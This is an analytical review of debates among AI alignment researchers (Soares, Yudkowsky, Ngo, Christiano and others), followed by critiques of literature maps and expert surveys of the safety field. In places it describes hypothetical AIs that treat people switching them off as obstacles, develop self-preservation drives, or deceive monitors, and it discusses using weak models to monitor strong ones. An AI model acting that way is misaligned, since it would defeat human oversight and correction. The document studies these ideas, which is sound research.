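In notes written afterwards, Soares compared a good plan to a laser. He argued that a plan that works whatever happens must include ways of staying on target, as a laser might refocus in fog, and that people who try to switch the AI off are one more obstacle to correct for. He thought the main disagreement was over whether the world can manage without such plans. He spent almost none of his effort on aligning systems that memorise shallow patterns, because he expected the real difficulties to come with a later kind of AI. He guessed that Ngo thought work on present systems would mostly be enough, or would at least be good preparation, and he asked Ngo to correct him.

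If Soares was right, the dividing premise was whether lessons from current models carry over. But both sides could count the same model as evidence. Ngo thought GPT-3 suggested that reasoning can come without agency, while Yudkowsky thought it suggested that abilities generalise even more than he had claimed in 2008. He had been arguing then with the economist Robin Hanson, who thought AI would have to learn each domain separately. Soares admitted that GPT-3 had surprised him, but still predicted that shallow systems would not be enough. When Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the subject later in the series, Yudkowsky called GPT-3 "some evidence" for a view close to Christiano's.

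Christiano's disagreement with Yudkowsky was more about the chance to correct mistakes. In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, meaning how quickly AI goes from useful to overwhelming, Christiano wrote that the two sides disagree mainly about what happens before superintelligence, not after it. If AI changes the world a great deal before then, people will have had weaker systems to learn from. Yudkowsky, commenting as he read the essay, thought this framing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come further in the future, even if they expect them to come longer before superintelligence.

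Christiano and Yudkowsky also argued over individual results. In October Yudkowsky noted "an iota of evidence" for Christiano. In November he wrote that EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames, would flatly refute Christiano's view of modern AI if the report was true. He presumably reasoned that if progress is gradual, such a jump is unlikely in an area where DeepMind, a leading AI company, had already made a serious effort.

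Nobody in these conversations changed sides, but Ngo and Yudkowsky each conceded smaller points. Ngo withdrew his suggestion that following rules is a natural way for minds to work, as far too general. Yudkowsky accepted Ngo's point that evolution made humans unusually good at learning new things because each person has to relearn what their parents knew. Yudkowsky also told Ngo that people who don't know how intelligence works will imagine abilities to be more separate than they are. Ngo replied that the same ignorance leads people to lump separate abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed, but neither could say which bias was stronger.

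Ngo then wrote up his positive case, beginning with the "grand challenges" that AIs had already met while still far from general. Yudkowsky doubted that he could summarise Ngo's position fairly, or convey his own without something like homework exercises, which he had not managed to devise. His view may still be correct, but if he cannot convey his argument, other researchers have little to check.

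### Soares's review of other people's plans

In 2022 Soares reviewed his colleagues' plans and asked whether each dealt with what he calls the sharp left turn, the point at which an AI's abilities begin to work far outside its training while its alignment does not. His main analogy is evolution. It selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but humans then became clever enough to invent birth control.

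One plan was to train a second system alongside the AI to report what the AI knows, including any thoughts of deception. Soares objected that after the turn the AI would think in new concepts that the second system could not read. If the second system kept up, it would have to be so capable that someone would need to ensure that it, too, remained honest. According to Soares's summary, another researcher, Vivek Hebbar, had suggested that with the right objective each step of training would make an AI both more capable and better aligned. Soares answered that this assumes all the AI's abilities come from training. Much of what humans can do today comes from their culture and textbooks rather than their genes, and an AI might also gain abilities in ways that don't change its values.

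By his count, at least nine of the approaches either assumed the hard problem away or tried to avoid it. About three lines of research supported by MIRI addressed part of it, and one or two others might help if they succeeded far beyond his expectations. He wrote that he was "slightly pleasantly surprised" to find so many. His main complaint was that most of the field was working on something else. He thought the problem was of normal difficulty and that hardly anyone was trying to solve it.

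Soares wrote most of the dialogues himself, with imaginary versions of his colleagues, and warned that he had probably misunderstood them. But he quoted Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman directly, because he could not work out Armstrong's view from his published work. Armstrong wanted an AI's goals to change along with its picture of the world. He and his colleagues had started with image classifiers. In their test, a program learns from labelled pictures of faces, each with a word written on it that always matches the expression. It is then given pictures where the word and the expression don't match, such as a smiling face with "SAD" on it. The program should detect that either feature could explain the labels it was given, and ask a person which one is meant.

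Armstrong expected people to ask why he was working on such a narrow example. He answered that after many years he had concluded that philosophy, mathematics and modelling had "(temporarily?) run their course", and that experiments were now needed to produce new theory, which he said they had already begun to do. Soares thought that asking people about ambiguous cases was well worth doing, but shallow, and he did not see how it would help anyone point a much more capable AI at a goal. They disagreed about whether theory or experiment should come first. Armstrong had done theoretical work for years, so his preference for experiments did not come from ignorance of theory.

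Gorman's reply is harder to classify because she accepted some of Soares's doubts about current systems but drew the opposite practical conclusion. She agreed that aligning AGI is not just a scaled-up version of making narrow systems robust. But since nobody knows when or where superintelligence will appear, she thought researchers had to scale the problem down to something they could study now.

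Soares had also criticised a proposal to build AIs that are generally truthful. One of its proposers replied in the comments that the group had never meant to solve the hard part of alignment. They hoped that work on truthfulness would leave society better prepared and attract talented people who might learn something useful for alignment. The commenter could not yet see the hard part clearly and worried that tackling it directly too early would produce work that missed the point. They accepted that Soares could blame them for choosing a different problem, but not for misunderstanding his. They also thought the field would be healthier if more people worked on the central problems.

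This reply weakens Soares's count because he had treated the proposal as a failed answer to his question, when it addressed a different one. He may have made the same mistake about other people whose dialogue he wrote. The reply leaves intact his complaint that few people work on the hard part, which the commenter largely shared.

Another reader asked why studying present systems should tell us so little about later ones, when scientists learn about human brains from animal brains. Someone trying to answer on Soares's behalf said that a perfect understanding of current models would not be useless, but that once people build the equivalent of a human, they would have very little time to study it before someone accidentally destroys the world. On this answer, lessons from current models partly carry over, but nobody will have time to learn the rest.

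Other researchers told Soares that if he was right, language models would turn out to be oddly bad at ethical questions, and they could change course then. He objected that his view did not imply this, and that he expected little more advance evidence than people already had. The dispute is hard to end because one side is waiting for evidence from future models, and the other believes the decisive evidence will come too late to use.

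### Does anybody work on aligning superintelligence?

In June 2026, two people who work on AI safety published a post, *PSA*, which claimed that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence. They wrote it after talking to someone who had assumed that a large part of the safety community does. They listed only the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which pursues a theoretical idea of Christiano's; probably a newly announced group called Sequent; parts of Google DeepMind; and some people at universities or working alone. They described most other safety work, such as evaluations, policy and the study of misalignment, as indirect. They added that this was not necessarily a mistake, and that neither of them worked on alignment.

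The authors later corrected the post. They replaced the original title, calling it "unnecessarily provocative", and said that much or perhaps all of the community's other work also aims at aligned superintelligence, but less directly. They kept the list but were not confident about what belonged on it.

One commenter replied that "a few hundred people" probably do direct alignment work, including people who study how to supervise AI, why models generalise as they do, and what happens inside them. The commenter expected many of these techniques to remain important as AI becomes more powerful. Much of the work assumes that people will first align slightly superhuman systems and then go on from there, which the commenter called "building the plane as we fly it". They argued that it would be a stretch to say such work isn't alignment because it might not scale forever. They said this even though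 they thought ARC was doing some of the most promising work on methods that do scale, and saw a real chance that the other methods would break down.

Nobody in the thread published a count, and "almost nobody" and "a few hundred" could both describe the same field, depending on whether work on current models counts. Another commenter guessed that this work was left off the list because aligning superintelligence may be a very different problem, and people who try to align weak models will be drawn to methods that work only because the models are weak. The commenter was unsure how far to believe this. Others found the list inconsistent because it included some of Google DeepMind's work on debate, a method that one of them said clearly does not scale indefinitely.

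Someone also asked whether the authors meant methods for AIs of any ability or only for the earliest superintelligent ones. Aligning the earliest ones might be much easier, and it might be enough if those AIs then have time to work out how to align their successors. Ngo had hoped for something close to this in 2021, but Yudkowsky had thought it required an AI that was already dangerous.

The longest argument in the thread was about theory. One commenter thought theoretical alignment was in a slump because people had built capable AI mostly by adding data and computing power, without understanding intelligence, and would probably have to align it by trial and error too. A defender of ARC replied that its methods are meant for language models, and that many theorists had long expected such models to lead to AGI.

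Both sides then cited historical examples. People were canning food about 50 years before germ theory explained why it worked, and building steam engines about 100 years before thermodynamics. On the other hand, Einstein developed general relativity largely from theoretical principles, and it took physicists a century to detect the gravitational waves he predicted. One commenter claimed that there was no developed theory of reactors when physicists built the Chicago Pile, the first nuclear reactor. Another objected that physicists already knew about chain reactions and had invented control rods. In the clearest change of mind in the thread, the first commenter struck out the claim and applied it instead to the experimental piles of 1939 to 1941.

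History may be a poor guide, because inventors could usually survive their mistakes. One reader noted that an explosion in Alfred Nobel's laboratory killed only five people. Another commenter conceded that theory without experiments has a poor record, but saw no alternative, because testing methods on a superintelligence means first building "the thing that kills us". A reply argued that experiments on weaker systems may teach us enough, and that nobody can delay superintelligence for long anyway. The commenter called the choice a judgment call and had no clear argument either way.

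Some people want theory first in alignment research because they believe there will be no second attempt, though they don't believe that theory usually comes first. They would want the same order in any field that allowed only one attempt. If they came to expect several attempts, they would lose much of their reason for distrusting experiments.

### How much of the problem is solved

By early 2026 some researchers had come to expect those further attempts. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks current methods will be enough, since people can fail at alignment many times and learn from it. He does not expect any single model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models are expensive, they improve slowly during training,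 and progress has been very smooth.

David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, changed his estimate more than anyone else in these exchanges. In January 2026 he lowered his probability that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. He did so partly because he had found current models better aligned than he expected, and he was also optimistic about using weaker, aligned models to monitor stronger ones. Soares would not accept the behaviour of current models as evidence.

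Transformer also describes a finding that people interpret in opposite ways. In 2019, well-known researchers still debated whether AI could ever learn human values. Language models then learned a great deal about those values from human writing, which Garriga-Alonso counts as progress. But Soares had said in 2022 that he never expected language models to have special trouble with ethical questions. He worries about whether a far more capable AI would act on what it understands.

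Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, agrees with Garriga-Alonso that developers can improve their safeguards with each new model. His colleague Evan Hubinger values deliberately misaligned test models because they also let people try a method, fail and try again. But neither thinks the problem is solved. Leike says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman, and Hubinger considers supervising smarter systems the crucial problem. Yudkowsky still fears there won't be time for repeated attempts before AGI.

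Hubinger was more worried in September, after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about self-improving AI. Singh reported in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* that Hubinger agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. Hubinger said Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one. Around the same time, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

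Garriga-Alonso and Hubinger both know how current models behave but disagree about what comes next. Garriga-Alonso expects progress to stay smooth. Hubinger worries about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve their own successors, a process he says is happening faster than Anthropic had thought. Christiano and Yudkowsky had much the same argument in 2021. Smooth progress so far does not show whether Garriga-Alonso or Hubinger is right, because Hubinger is worried about a process that has only begun.

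### Funders, forums and employers

Researchers might also disagree because they work in separate communities, each with its own funders, forums, conferences and employers. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one such community, whose ways of recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They examined this in web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Someone who enters the field through this community may learn its main assumptions at the same time as they meet their future colleagues and funders.

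This helps to explain the distance between the safety community and the ethics community, which has its own conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. It explains much less about the disputes above, because Yudkowsky, Ngo, Christiano and Soares all belong to the community that Ahmed and her co-authors describe. They post on the same few forums, comment on each other's drafts and have had long, mostly friendly arguments, but they still disagree about basic premises.

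Funding and belief are correlated within this community. Soares noted that MIRI funded, or had offered to fund, nearly every researcher he thought was doing original work that would help with the sharp left turn, so it was "no coincidence" that he thought well of people MIRI supported. Similarly, Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that most people close to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, got stuck on different points from the people he used to argue with. Funders choose researchers who share their views, but researchers may also come to share their funders' views, and neither remark shows which came first.

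Researchers see different evidence depending on where they work. In the June 2026 thread, one commenter said that people inside AI companies probably have relevant private information, but that their incentives and the way companies select staff also affect what they believe. Another complained that companies now share much less, and that outsiders often cannot use the largest models, let alone train them. A third pointed out that people who make commercial models more honest are learning about scalable oversight without publishing it. Outsiders who think that work on current models teaches us little may therefore be unaware of some of its results.

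But people also choose where to work based on their beliefs. Garriga-Alonso left his job because he thought the problem was nearly solved, and Coxon left his because he thought the companies were behaving irresponsibly. If many people do the same, each organisation will end up with staff who agree with its strategy, even if working there never changed anyone's mind. Hubinger shares Coxon's fears but has stayed at Anthropic, so where researchers work is not a reliable guide to what they believe.

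### Whose disagreements these are

The people in these exchanges are mostly well known in one community, and they are arguing about loss of control. No one in the three exchanges argues for putting bias or other present harms first. The participants also had reasons to leave things out in public. Yudkowsky declined to name the pivotal act he really had in mind. In their two September conversations, he and Ngo said little about geopolitics, partly because Ngo considered public claims about it sensitive, though he suspected it was behind some of their disagreement. For example, Ngo thought countries might monitor every AGI project well enough to work together, while Yudkowsky thought this politically impossible. Whether people get a second chance may depend on such cooperation as much as on how AI systems think. According to MIRI's index, they returned to the subject later in the series and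 discussed with Carl Shulman how the US and China might coordinate.

Two people can argue at length about a point that is central to neither person's view. Yudkowsky asked readers not to summarise the conversations by naming his "main" idea, because he talks about whatever the other person doubts. He had spent hours on the connection between planning and danger because people kept disputing it, though he considered it an obvious background fact. If he had talked with someone else, a different premise might have seemed central.

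Finally, people write at length when they disagree. A researcher who uses a result from another approach has no reason to start a thread about it, and may only cite it.

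## What maps of the literature show

Researchers map a literature by collecting many papers, sorting them by subject, and looking at who wrote with whom or which texts resemble each other. The map includes researchers who quietly work together as well as those who argue in public.

### Safety and ethics at twelve conferences

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped the divide between the safety community, which concentrates on loss of control and catastrophic risk, and the ethics community, which concentrates on bias, accountability and present harm. The study started with 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general, and the other three specialise in ethics, fairness or security.

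The study used 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords drawn from surveys of the two fields, and 11,831 papers matched at least one. In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, the keywords caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but they also let in many irrelevant papers, with false-positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then read the titles and abstracts and removed papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions. One agreed with 91% of them and the other with 94%.

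The 2,874 papers that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety, the 2,959 that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the remaining 609 as mixed. Each author's label came from the combined scores of their papers.

The study's keywords define safety much more broadly than the fear of losing control of AI, and they separate it from ethics in some odd ways. "Explainability", "testing" and "validation" are safety keywords, while "hate speech", "copyright" and "transparency" are ethics keywords. A paper on explaining loan decisions to rejected applicants could therefore count as pure safety if it contained "explainability" and none of the ethics keywords.

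The chosen conferences also cover the ethics community better than the safety community. The two ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers, while SaTML, the specialist conference closest to safety, supplied 112. Many people who worry about loss of control publish on web forums, as preprints or in company reports, and the study includes none of these.

### Who writes with whom

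Homophily is the share of links in a network that join members of the same group. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara work on safety, and Dev and Eva work on ethics. Ana has written a paper with Ben, Ben with Cara, Cara with Dev, and Dev with Eva. Three of these four links join people in the same group, so homophily is 75%.

Whether 75% is high depends on what chance would produce. Five people make ten possible pairs, and four of those pairs are within a group (three in safety, one in ethics), so random links would give 40% on average. The figure can also be calculated for each group. Three links involve a safety author and two of them stay within safety, which gives 67%. Two links involve an ethics author and one stays within ethics, which gives 50%. The overall figure is higher than both because the link between Cara and Dev is included in each group's calculation but is counted only once in the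 whole network.

Roytburg and Miller limited their author network to the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the collection, since it would otherwise have been too sparse to analyse. Homophily was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. They compared this with two null models, one that shuffles the labels among the authors and one that shuffles the links but keeps each author's number of links the same. The real network had significantly more homophily than either. They don't report the null models' homophily, but chance would produce about 50% for two groups of similar size.

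They also built a network that links papers with a shared author. Homophily was lower in this network, at 71.2%, and was 46.5% for safety papers. Roytburg and Miller attribute the difference to a few people who write with both groups. In the toy network, Cara might write a safety paper with Ben and an ethics paper with Dev. The two papers would then be linked, even though Ben and Dev have never worked together. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected nodes, homophily rose to 90.7% among authors and to 62.0% for safety papers.

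### The mixed authors

Of the 4,564 authors, 2,328 (51.0%) are mixed, so the 83.1% depends heavily on how the study counted them. Roytburg and Miller describe it as the share of collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". By their own definitions this can't be right. A pure safety author has never published a paper with an ethics keyword, and a pure ethics author has never published one with a safety keyword. Any paper they wrote together would contain neither kind of keyword, and the study would have left it out. Pure authors on opposite sides therefore cannot be linked, and homophily among pure authors would be 100%.

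The published percentages imply that Roytburg and Miller assigned each mixed author to one side or the other, presumably the side whose keywords that author used more, though they don't describe this step. For every link between the groups, the 73.5% figure for safety implies 2.77 links within safety (2.77 out of 3.77), and the 68.2% figure for ethics implies 2.14 links within ethics. Together that makes 4.91 links within groups out of 5.91, or 83.1%. This is exactly the overall figure, so no links are left for a third group. If authors were assigned by their keywords, 83.1% is the share of links between people who lean the same way, and about half of those people have published something with keywords from the other side.

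Some of this homophily also comes from the way authors get their labels. A joint paper counts towards both authors' labels, which makes the labels more likely to match. Suppose two authors have two papers each, one of them joint, and a coin toss assigns each paper to one of two subjects. If an author has one paper on each subject, another toss decides their label. Each author then has a three in four chance of getting the joint paper's label, so the chance that their labels match is (3/4)² + (1/4)², or 62.5%. Homophily is above 50% even though neither author prefers their own group. For two people who only ever write together, it would be 100%.

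Neither null model corrects for this, because both break the connection between a joint paper and its authors' labels. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then work out the authors' labels again from them. The gap between the communities would probably remain, but it would look smaller than 83.1% against 50%.

### Distances and go-betweens

Roytburg and Miller also counted the steps between authors. In the toy network, Ana is four steps from Eva, through Ben, Cara and Dev. The table shows the share of author pairs in the real network that are within a given number of steps of each other.

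| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher can reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. Roytburg and Miller take this as confirmation of the schism. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers can reach each other within five steps, so an ethics researcher is on average no closer to other ethics researchers than to safety researchers. At seven steps, mixed pairs no longer differ significantly from the average for pairs within a group. These figures fit a close-knit safety group and a scattered ethics group at least as well as they fit two closed camps.

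The 21.5% is also hard to reconcile with the table. If the labels are random, safety-ethics pairs are a random sample of all pairs and should reach each other as often as the average pair does. The table's three figures for five steps average about 18% if the two groups are similar in size. Roytburg and Miller may have treated the mixed authors differently when calculating the 21.5%, which would explain part of the gap if those authors are better connected than the rest.

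Roytburg and Miller's most striking claim is that cooperation between the safety and ethics communities depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups. However, when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels that assign authors to safety or ethics, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this dependence arises because a small number of authors write with a great many others, and only about five percentage points are related to the split between safety and ethics. For the top 5% of authors, the figure is 88.1% with the real labels and 86.4% with shuffled ones.

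Shuffling the links instead of the labels lowers the top 1%'s share to 38.3%. The real network is therefore more centralised than the number of co-authors each author has would explain, but that is true of the network as a whole, so we can't learn much about the divide from it. Nor can we learn much from the network's fragility. Removing the 100 best-connected authors reduces the top 1%'s share of the paths to zero, which Roytburg and Miller call a sign of "extreme fragility", but the same happens in both null models.

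The study gives reasonable evidence that researchers who lean towards safety and researchers who lean towards ethics write papers together less often than chance would predict. It is weaker evidence that this separation is unusual, because Roytburg and Miller don't compare safety and ethics with any other pair of specialities. Researchers in computer vision and machine translation, for example, may write together just as rarely.

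Co-authorship also misses much of what integration would involve. Someone who audits a hiring program for racial bias might use an interpretability method from the safety community and cite its inventors without meeting them. The co-authorship network would not show that one group had used the other's results. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations because citations are a noisy sign of how people receive a paper. They acknowledge that they measured social and institutional separation, and that ideas may still pass between the groups.

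### The divisions within alignment research

This network puts agent foundations, interpretability and scalable oversight in a single group, so it can't show whether researchers in those approaches keep apart. In an older study, *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues looked for such divisions in the texts themselves. They gathered more than 50 million words of articles, blog posts, books and interview transcripts, then analysed the two largest suitable sources, which were 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site for alignment researchers, and 707 preprints.

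Kirchner and colleagues used a language model called SPECTER to turn the title and abstract of each text into a list of 768 numbers, so that similar texts received similar numbers. Many forum posts have no abstract, so they used the opening paragraphs instead. They then sorted the texts into five clusters with k-means, a standard method that places five centres among the texts, assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its texts, and repeats these last two steps until the groups settle. They chose a name for each cluster after seeing who had written the most in it, and checked the name against the cluster's most common words.

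| Cluster | Articles | Subject | Most prolific authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | 567 | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning | Levine (55), Abbeel (34) |
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Concepts and formal theory | Armstrong (154), Garrabrant (95) |
| Tool alignment | 593 | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | Steinhardt (20), Hendrycks (17) |
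| AI governance | 383 | The politics, economics and ethics of the transition to advanced AI | Kokotajlo (21), Dafoe (19) |
| Value alignment | 670 | Working out what people prefer, and stopping AI systems from acting against it | Armstrong (54), Byrnes (32) |

(The clusters contain 3,201 articles, more than the 2,845 from the two sources, and Kirchner and colleagues don't account for the difference.)

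Researchers in the different clusters tended to publish in different places. Work on foundations, values and governance appeared mostly on the Alignment Forum, and work on agents and tools mostly as preprints. A map based on conference papers, like Roytburg and Miller's, would therefore miss much of the theory. But some researchers worked in more than one cluster. Stuart Armstrong was among the five most prolific authors in four of the five clusters, and Paul Christiano in two. They may be exceptions, since people who publish that much are more likely to appear in several clusters.

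The study by Kirchner and colleagues can't establish how many approaches there were, because k-means returns five clusters whenever it is set to find five, even if the texts form a continuous spread. They chose the number by checking how much each extra cluster improved the fit, and they concede that the choice was partly subjective. They also warn that articles with similar texts need not share a method or an agenda. The clusters did stay in place when the researchers added several thousand newer preprints, which supports their map.

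They found those preprints with a classifier, a program trained to distinguish alignment preprints from other AI papers that alignment researchers cite. Given one paper of each kind, it would rate the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. That was accurate enough to be useful, but it suggests that many alignment preprints already read much like ordinary AI research. If so, the boundary between alignment and the rest of AI research was also unclear.

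The map is now mainly of historical interest. Kirchner and colleagues published it in June 2022, when language models were just one example of a "tool". None of its clusters corresponds to evaluations or to monitoring untrusted models.

### Three years of lists

For later years, people have read the work and sorted it into lists by judgement. Arb Research's review lists roughly 60 research agendas in its 2024 edition and about 70 in its third edition, from 2025.

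| Edition | Links | Main headings |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 200 | Understand existing models; control the thing; make AI solve it; theory |
| 2024 | about 300 | Understand existing models; control the thing; safety by design; make AI solve it; theory; miscellaneous |
| 2025 | about 800 | Black-box safety; white-box safety; safety by construction; make AI solve it; theory; multi-agent first; evals |

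In the 2025 edition, "black-box" work studies or changes a model's behaviour without looking inside it, and "white-box" work is interpretability. The number of links grew much faster than the field. In their *Methodology*, the reviewers put the field's growth at around 20% a year and say they also searched more thoroughly.

Some changes in the headings reflect changes in the research. Evaluations used to be part of "understand existing models", but in 2025 there were so many that the reviewers gave them their own heading. Other changes reflect only the reviewers' revised views on how to classify the work. Steven Byrnes studies the brain circuits behind human social instincts, in the hope of building something similar into AI. The reviewers put his work under "control the thing" in 2024 and under "safety by construction" in 2025, with almost the same description. They moved research on formal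 guarantees in the same way. Someone who compared only the headings might think that these researchers had changed direction.

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* noted that much of the most interesting work had ended up under "miscellaneous". The reviewers suspected that their categories were wrong or that a tree was the wrong structure. They also called the agenda "an odd unit", because one agenda may involve several teams and one researcher may work on several agendas. In 2025 they let the same people and papers appear in more than one place.

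Agendas also differ greatly in size, so counting them exaggerates how divided the field is. For 2024, the reviewers estimated that more than 1,000 people worked full-time on what they call iterative alignment, the usual practice of adjusting a model by its outputs. They estimated one person for Byrnes's agenda and half a person for another, on the boundaries between agents and their surroundings, yet each of the three counts as one entry. Even the large estimates are rough. A year later, the reviewers put iterative alignment at "over 500 in some sense", although the field was supposedly growing.

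Researchers have corrected some of the entries about themselves. The reviewers added Byrnes to the 2024 list after he commented that he was missing. They also guess which problem each agenda would help with if it succeeded. Alex Altair, who works on the mathematics of agency, told them that one of the problems they had assigned to him didn't belong there, and that they had overstated how difficult he assumed alignment would be. The website's counts for 2025 are based on the same kind of guess. According to the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 24 agendas address the difficulty of specifying human values, and only 6 address the tendency of a capable agent to resist correction. If these guesses are roughly right, many agendas that look separate share a problem, though they may not accept the same solution.

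The reviewers tried to automate some of the work by asking a language model to revise their categories to fit the papers, and by using automated clustering. They found the results not very good and went back to sorting by hand, but they don't explain what was wrong with the clusters. Kirchner and colleagues were happier with their clusters, but they wanted only five broad groups. The reviewers needed about 70 narrow ones, some of which are defined by what researchers hope to achieve rather than by the words they use. Automated searches also systematically missed relevant links, so the reviewers read through the candidates themselves.

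Maps of the field differ on whether to separate theory from experiments, a division that causes much argument among alignment researchers. The Shallow reviews have given theory its own heading every year, including 2025. The *technical ai safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, sorts the field by research area and doesn't separate the two. The researcher warned that the categories were probably biased towards familiar areas, and that the amount of detail on a topic reflected how well the researcher knew it, not necessarily its importance.

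### Separation and disagreement

Even a perfect map of who works with whom would not explain why the communities stay apart. Roytburg and Miller suggest that two arguments keep them separate. Many people in the ethics community think that talk of unlikely catastrophes diverts money and attention from people whom AI is harming now. Engineers complain that demands for justice or inclusivity are too vague to build into a model. These disagreements are about priorities and what counts as useful work.

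Yet Roytburg and Miller, who propose shared benchmarks and joint conferences, conclude that the barriers seem "more social and institutional than they are intellectual". Their reason is that the two communities study related subjects. Both want to know why a model produced a given output, for example, and both want people to be able to supervise complex systems. But people can study the same subject and disagree about it completely. Safety and ethics researchers might avoid each other because they reject each other's priorities, or they might get on well but go to different conferences. Homophily would be equally high in both cases, but a joint conference would do much more good in the second.

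Maps based on texts have the opposite weakness. They can put opponents side by side, because people who disagree about a plan have to use the same words to discuss it. For example, Nate Soares's objections to Armstrong's work on changing goals would probably appear right next to that work.

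## What surveys of researchers show

Researchers who write papers together or use the same terms can still believe different things. A survey is a way to ask them directly what they believe, though the answers depend on who replies and how they read the questions.

### What AI experts believe and which terms they know

Field (2025) emailed about 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and got answers from 111. Most of the people on the mailing list had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the survey. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field took the statements from objections that AI experts had raised in 42 earlier interviews.

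Field describes two worldviews. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks. Field bases this division on correlations between answers to the survey's statements. But a smooth spread of opinion would produce the same correlations, so they don't show that experts form two camps.

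The table gives each profession's average answers to seven of the statements. AGI here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
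| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Academics and people in industry gave similar answers, but safety researchers' answers differed from both. Safety researchers were only slightly more likely than the others to expect self-preservation drives, but far less likely to think people could turn the AI off. The groups therefore seem to disagree more about whether people could stop advanced AIs than about what drives those AIs will have. However, the safety researchers' averages are all exact multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of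 them answered. If so, one person changing an answer from 1 to 5 would move an average by 0.57.

Field also asked how well people knew various technical terms, which is direct evidence on shared vocabulary. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem. For scalable oversight the share was 58%. It was 63% for instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. It reached 77% for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or well.)

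Some of this unfamiliarity is ordinary specialisation, since 43% of the same respondents had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a textbook principle of machine learning. The gap is wider among academics, of whom 26% had at most heard of that principle and 63% had at most heard of scalable oversight. An alignment researcher who uses "scalable oversight" in a talk at a general conference can therefore expect much of the audience not to know the term in any of its senses.

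Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Among people who knew scalable oversight well, 15% thought we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and the comparison includes safety researchers, who know the terms and are worried. Knowing about instrumental convergence was also only weakly correlated with rejecting the claim that risks are overstated. The correlation was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

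The survey also included a small experiment in which Field randomly assigned each person one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings about AI or technology in general, and one was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI. People's opinions hardly changed, and the differences between the texts were not statistically significant. The result doesn't support the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test of what knowing the literature would do.

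### Which research experts would fund

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to judge research rather than risks. They divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers, most of whom had published on those areas. Fifty-three took part between December 2024 and March 2025, and each rated only areas they knew.

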